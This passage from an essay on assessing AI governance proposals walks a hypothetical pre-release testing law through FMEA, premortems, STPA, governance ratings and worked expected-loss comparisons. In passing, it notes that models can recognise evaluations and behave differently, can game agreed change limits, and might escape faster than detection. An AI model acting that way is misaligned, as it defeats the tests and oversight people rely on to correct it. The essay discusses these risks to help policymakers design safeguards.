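The incidents of 2026 are evidence for resilience so far, because people noticed the known failures, sometimes late, and repaired most of the damage. But METR's reviewers attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities, so a good record with these models is weak evidence about much stronger ones. The record also can't include failures that leave nobody to recover. Anyone who wants to rely on recovery from a stronger model should therefore have to show, in drills against the best models available, that detection and removal are still getting faster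 than escape.

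## How to assess an intervention before adopting it

Legislators and developers often have to choose an intervention before anyone can run a drill to test whether people would recover from a failure. They can still find many of the intervention's weaknesses by studying its design.

Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would make developers give each frontier model to a national testing office 30 days before release. If the office doesn't object in that time, the developer may release the model. An assessment of this testing law could follow eight steps:

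1. State what the intervention assumes. The law works only if examiners can find dangerous abilities within 30 days, if the developer hands over the version it will release, and if the legal definition covers the models that matter.
2. List the ways it could fail. Examiners might miss an ability. A delay might keep a useful model from network defenders, or officials might object to a model because they dislike the company.
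3. Map what the safeguards share. If the office borrows the developer's tests and computers, one flaw could defeat the company's check and the government's.
4. Ask how people would notice each failure. For each one, write down who would see it, what they would see and how long that would take. If the first sign of a missed ability would be an attack, the law also needs tests after release.
5. Estimate the time and cost of reversal, for the effects as well as the rule. Repealing the law might take a year, and nobody can recall model weights that a developer has published.
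6. Ask who would gain by capturing or misusing it. Large developers would gain from tests that only they can afford, and a president would gain a way to delay a critic's product.
7. Ask whether it will weaken as models improve. A test becomes less useful once models can tell that they are being tested.
8. Plan for its failure. Decide in advance who will act if the office loses its staff or approves a dangerous model, and what sign will tell them to start.

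Assessors should answer the same questions about the main alternative and about doing nothing, because any proposal looks bad to someone who studies only its failures. They should also match their effort to the stakes. A developer can assess a new filter in an afternoon, but a national licensing law deserves months of work.

### Finding the assumptions

In *AI Governance at the Frontier* (2025), Mina Narayanan, Jessica Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe a method for the first step of an assessment. They break a proposal into why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. They then ask which risks matter and who should have primary oversight, whether the people with jobs under the proposal can do them, and whether the proposed tools would achieve the proposal's aims.

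They applied these questions to five American proposals: OpenAI's 2023 account of its own safety policies, a plan from three civil society groups, an academic paper on frontier regulation, California's SB 1047 and a framework from four US senators. Four assume the government has enough skilled staff for technical tasks such as setting standards. Four assume outside auditors exist and have the capacity and access to do their work. All five depend on developers, users and officials sharing information. The proposals differ much more on which techniques reduce risk, and only SB 1047 assumes a developer can shut a model down completely.

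When many policies depend on the same assumption, it is worth spending money early to help make that assumption true. Training examiners, for example, helps whether Congress later chooses audits or licenses, so it keeps both options open. But if the assumption is false, several policies can fail together. A country that can't hire examiners would struggle with nearly everything on CSET's list.

Mina Narayanan and colleagues also sort assumptions into four kinds: facts about the world, the capacity of the people involved, the effectiveness of the tools, and values. These depend on one another. For example, the view that government should oversee frontier AI has little practical use if government lacks the staff. Narayanan and colleagues recommend looking for sets of assumptions that must all hold, but leave that analysis to others.

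If the testing law depends on four assumptions, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 41 percent. The chance is higher if the assumptions tend to hold together, perhaps because they all depend on the same budget, but then a single budget cut could make them all fail.

CSET's sample is small, and the proposals date from 2023 and 2024. The method also leaves out when to act, because the proposals rarely covered it. This is a serious omission for AI policy, since a law may rest on sound assumptions and still come too late.

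### Scoring failures

Engineers often list what could go wrong using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the American military developed in the late 1940s. A team maps a process and writes down how each step could fail. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (how bad the effects are), occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to catch before it does harm). The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and usually deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

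A team assessing the testing law might produce this:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials delay a disfavored company's model | 5 | 4 | 7 | 140 |
| Examiners miss an ability that could cause a catastrophe | 10 | 2 | 6 | 120 |
| The office runs out of time and an ordinary model goes out untested | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |

The catastrophe ties with a missed deadline and ranks below a political delay. This ranking is unreliable because the scores give only an order. A severity of 10 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily two and a half times worse. Suppose that a severity of 10 stands for a million units of damage and 4 for 100, and that an occurrence score of 2 means once in 1,000 years and 6 means once in two years. The catastrophe then causes an average of 1,000 units of damage a year and the missed deadline causes 50, even though the products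 of their scores are equal.

Multiplying the scores also exaggerates some small disagreements. Raising the detection score from 1 to 2 adds 100 to the product if the other two scores are both 10, but only 4 if they are both 2.

*Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, 2012) also found problems in British hospitals. Two similar teams from one organization analyzed the same process and drew similar maps, but they listed different failures and gave very different scores. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) checked two teams' work on two antibiotics against direct observation, other professionals' opinions and incident reports. Both teams had mapped the process accurately but missed the kind of failure that the hospital's staff reported most often.

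The analysis also takes a lot of staff time. In the published hospital studies that Dean Franklin and colleagues reviewed, an analysis took about eight people and eight meetings of 90 minutes, or 96 hours of staff time. At the hospital in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 topics over six months and finished eight. Seven of the other 11 were not finished because the participants had no time.

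Dean Franklin and colleagues recommend that assessors keep the map but stop relying on the numbers. The car industry has kept the three ratings but, according to the engineering podcast *Quality during Design*, its latest standard uses a matrix to turn them into an action priority. An AI assessor could go further and replace the ratings with quantities such as the number of people harmed, a range for the yearly probability, and the number of days until someone notices. Any failure that could do irreversible harm should get attention first, however rare it seems.

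### Imagining that it has failed

People who have worked on a plan for months may be reluctant to criticize it. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem to make criticism easier. In the procedure described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), the leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until the leader has them all, and the project manager then uses the list to improve the plan.

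In one session, an executive explained that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired. In another, a team member who had said nothing at a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the military's laptops. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

For the testing law, the leader might announce that it is 2029 and that a model the office approved has helped someone shut down a power grid. One person might write that the only examiner who understood electrical systems had left, and another that developers had learned to submit models in the last week of December.

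Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. But *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, points out that the 1989 experiment he cited counted the reasons people gave without judging their quality.

The review describes two later experiments that are more informative. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for an H1N1 flu lockdown. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did, which is useful only if they were overconfident. In 2016, Gallop and Bischoff gave teams of experienced managers and engineers 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Blinded judges found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did.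 The premortem teams were also better at finding the surprises that had occurred in the real project.

Users also like the method, though people who already use a method tend to judge it less critically than others would. EFCOG, an association of US Department of Energy contractors, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and concluded that they were very good at identifying risks.

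Finding a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams that each came up with about 18 reasons their game might fail. Many of the reasons concerned excessive complexity, yet few teams simplified their plans. A legislative committee could guard against this by recording, for each reason the bill might fail, what it changed or why it changed nothing.

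### When nothing breaks

FMEA identifies ways that parts can fail, but accidents also happen when every part works as intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how an anti-theft device halted a ferry service in Washington state. A rental company had installed the device in its cars to disable them if they moved while the engine was off. The motion of the ferries triggered it, and the cars could not be driven off at the dock.

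Nancy Leveson, who tested the 27 missile programs with John Knight, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find such problems. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives the example of wrongful denial of benefits in a city that uses an algorithm to decide who gets welfare. The analysts then diagram who controls what and what information each controller gets back. They look for control actions that could be unsafe and work out why someone might take them.

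A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Under the testing law, the main control action is the office's objection to a release:

| How the objection could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The office doesn't make it when it should | A dangerous model goes on sale |
| The office makes it when it shouldn't | Hospitals wait for a model that could find flaws in their software |
| It comes at the wrong time | The developer has already published the weights |
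| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The objection expires before the developer has fixed the problem |

Suppose the office approves a model on day 20, and the developer then improves it and releases the new version on day 31. The examiners did their work correctly and the developer met its deadline, yet nobody outside the company tested the model that customers use. Something similar happened when Boeing made the 737 MAX's MCAS software more powerful without key aviation officials learning of it. The law could require the developer to submit a digital fingerprint of the tested model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model file. An inspector with access to the released model could then check whether it was the one the office tested.

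Leveson and Thomas don't estimate how likely each scenario is. They argue that failure probabilities suit parts that wear out at random, but not software or people. They also list an unsafe action even if another safeguard should catch it. This makes STPA good at finding problems but leaves planners to decide which to fix first. The handbook reports that STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. Leveson invented the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

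### Checking the assumptions later

An assumption that is true when a law passes may become false without anyone noticing. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, and 71 people died. Both carried equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when another plane comes too close. Its designers had assumed that airlines would train pilots to obey the equipment even if an air traffic controller told them something different, and that pilots would do so. The system's safety also depended on having two controllers on duty. Apparently nobody was checking whether these conditions still held. According to Leveson and Thomas, the Swiss air traffic control center had been breaking the staffing rule at night for a while, and an airline involved had long failed to give pilots that training.

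Leveson and Thomas want planners to record how and when someone will check each critical assumption, and what that person will do if it proves false. Some checks can wait for a "signpost", an event that makes the assumption doubtful. For the testing law, signposts might include a very capable model that falls below the compute threshold or the resignation of the office's only biologist.

The response should be planned in advance because people under pressure tend to explain warnings away. For example, if the office can't complete its tests, the law could let it hire an evaluator from a list it has already approved. An independent body should probably decide when this is needed, since the office's director may not want to admit the office has fallen behind.

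### Rating whole arrangements

Tony Rost takes a broader approach in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. He rates six existing arrangements on six criteria from political theory:

- Legitimacy: officials give reasons that the people affected could reasonably accept.
- Accountability: an independent body can see what happened, demand an explanation and impose consequences.
- Corrigibility: someone outside can correct or stop the AI system.
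- Non-domination: the people affected can effectively challenge decisions.
- Subsidiarity: authority sits at the lowest level that can use it well.
- Resilience: the arrangement has backups and degrades gracefully under stress.

The nuclear inspection system is in the list because people often propose it as a model for AI.

| Criterion | Sentencing software in US courts | FDA rules for AI medical devices | EU AI Act | IAEA nuclear inspections | UK AI Security Institute | AI developers' voluntary commitments |
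|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
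| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The FDA does best of the five that govern AI, largely because it can order recalls and withdraw approvals. Its one weak rating is for resilience, after staff cuts of about 15 percent. The UK institute fails on corrigibility because it can't make a developer change or withhold a model. Voluntary commitments fail on four criteria, although Rost gives developers some credit for correcting their own systems.

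Rost made all 36 ratings himself, using criteria he had developed, and he directs an organization that studies this kind of governance. He says another analyst could reasonably change some of them, such as the EU AI Act's resilience rating, which gives credit for many overlapping bodies even though most were not yet operating. He also can't tell whether voluntary commitments do badly because frontier models are hard to oversee or because developers wrote weak rules. He calls for independent raters, which would help make the ratings less dependent on his own judgment, and a larger sample might help separate the two explanations for voluntary commitments. Like FMEA scores, the ratings give only an order, so their sums would not be meaningful.

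Rost's account of where good designs stop working may be his most useful contribution to a new assessment. The FDA lets the maker of an AI device agree on a range of future changes in advance, so that it doesn't need a new approval for each one. That works until a system can game the agreed limits. Publicly available tests help outsiders check a developer's claims, but lose their value if models recognize them and behave differently. Rost cites research in which models detected evaluations with nearly 80 percent accuracy. An assessor of the testing law should therefore ask what protection would remain if the office could no longer trust its test results.

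### A gate and a layered regime compared

Once assessors have a list of failures, they can use rough numbers to find which ones would change the decision. Suppose a government is choosing between a single licensing gate and a layered regime. The gate has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, and a failure takes 24 months to notice and repair. The layered regime has a 6 percent chance of a failure that gets past all its layers, including the common-cause failures that the beta-factor model describes. But the regime includes monitoring, so people notice and repair the failure within three months. While either one is broken, it lets through 10 units of damage a month.

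The expected loss from a year's failures is the chance of failure multiplied by the damage that a failure does:

- Gate: 0.02 × 24 × 10 = 4.8
- Layered regime: 0.06 × 3 × 10 = 1.8

The layered regime fails three times as often but is much the better choice, because people repair it eight times as fast.

Now suppose each failure also causes a one-time, irreversible loss of 1,000 units, such as from a pandemic or the theft of a frontier model. The gate's expected loss rises by 0.02 × 1,000 to 24.8, and the layered regime's rises by 0.06 × 1,000 to 61.8. The gate is now better, because quick repair cannot undo the one-time loss.

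Changing one number at a time shows which estimates matter:

| Input | Value used | Ranking changes if harm is repairable | Ranking changes if each failure also costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate's yearly chance of failure | 2% | Below 0.75% | Above 5% |
| Layered regime's yearly chance of failure | 6% | Above 16% | Below 2.4% |
| Months to repair the gate | 24 | Below 9 | Above 209 |
| Months to repair the layered regime | 3 | Above 8 | Never |
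| Damage per month | 10 | Never | Above 133 |

When harm is repairable, the speed of repair matters as much as the chance of failure in ranking the two regimes. The damage per month doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for both. When each failure causes 1,000 units of harm, repair times hardly matter, and the ranking depends almost entirely on how often each regime fails.

The size of the irreversible loss matters most. The two regimes are equally good if it averages 75 units per failure, which is only seven and a half months of ordinary damage. The average would be 75 if 7.5 percent of failures caused a loss of 1,000 units and the rest caused none. Two people could therefore agree on every failure rate and repair time but choose different regimes, because one thinks 1 in 50 failures would be catastrophic and the other thinks 1 in 5 would.

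The timing of the loss matters too. So far, the loss has come as soon as the safeguard fails. Suppose instead that each month a failure continues brings a 5 percent chance that someone uses it to cause the loss of 1,000. The chance of that loss is then about 71 percent over 24 months and about 14 percent over three months. The expected losses become 19.0 for the gate and 10.4 for the layered regime, so layering is better again. The gate does better only if the monthly chance is above about 14 or 15 percent. Fast repair therefore helps even against irreversible harm, provided the harm usually takes a while to arrive.

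### Testing a choice across many futures

Nobody knows the size of the irreversible loss or how soon it would come. Robust decision making is a way to choose without agreeing on such numbers. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts calculate how each option would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and try to improve it. A 2012 US government study of the Colorado River used this approach to find which combinations of low flow and drought would leave people short of water.

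One common measure is regret, the difference between an option's result in a given future and the best result that any option would have achieved there. Suppose the government adds a combined regime, with a gate for the few most dangerous abilities and layers for everything else. It has a 2.5 percent chance of failing each year, takes four months to repair and costs one unit a year more to run than the others. Here is each option's expected loss in three futures, with the regret in parentheses:

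| Option | No irreversible loss | Loss of 100 per failure | Loss of 1,000 per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gate | 4.8 (3.0) | 6.8 (2.3) | 24.8 (0) |
| Layered regime | 1.8 (0) | 7.8 (3.3) | 61.8 (37.0) |
| Combined regime | 2.0 (0.2) | 4.5 (0) | 27.0 (2.2) |

The combined regime is best in only one of the three futures, but its largest regret is 2.2, compared with 3.0 for the gate and 37.0 for the layered regime. A cautious government that can't say which future is likely might choose it for that reason.

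But its lead is fragile. If the combined regime had a 3 percent chance of failing, its largest regret would be 7.4 and the gate would be the safer choice. Before building the combined regime, the government should therefore find out whether adding layers really leaves the gate's failure rate almost unchanged, or whether examiners would become less careful because they expect the layers to catch their mistakes.

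Choosing which futures to include also takes judgment. Adding one in which each failure causes a million units of loss would make the other columns almost irrelevant. Leaving out the column for 1,000 would make the layered regime look nearly as good as the gate. A fair analysis needs people who disagree about AI to help choose the futures.

### Guesses, gaps and interests

All the probabilities in these comparisons are invented, and estimates for real AI safeguards may not be much better. Even in aviation, with decades of test data, experts can be far off. Leveson and Thomas mention a manufacturer that expected a certain kind of failure in its aircraft batteries once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. An assessor should give ranges, say where they came from, and check whether the choice changes within them. If the layered regime's chance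 of failure could be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent, reporting it as 6.0 percent would hide the fact that the calculation can't rank the regime against the gate in the case with a loss of 1,000.

Some failures won't be on anyone's list. Two teams that work separately can roughly estimate how many they have missed, using a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team lists 20 failures, the other lists 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so it probably found about half of all failures, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, so they have missed about five. This estimate will usually be too low, because teams with similar training tend to miss the same things. It also leaves out failures that will become possible only with stronger models, which is a reason to repeat the exercise with each new generation.

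The people who do the assessment may also want a particular answer. An agency that hopes to run a licensing system may underestimate the risk of capture, and a developer that hopes to avoid one may exaggerate it. Carpenter and Moss's tests for capture can't show in advance which is right, because they require a record of what the regulator did. A legislature could instead pay two teams to list the ways the proposal could fail, one team chosen by its supporters and one by its opponents, and publish both lists. Each team could also predict how many models the office will examine late in its first year, or how long it will take to notice a planted flaw. Legislators could then compare the predictions with the results to decide which team's judgment to trust more next time.
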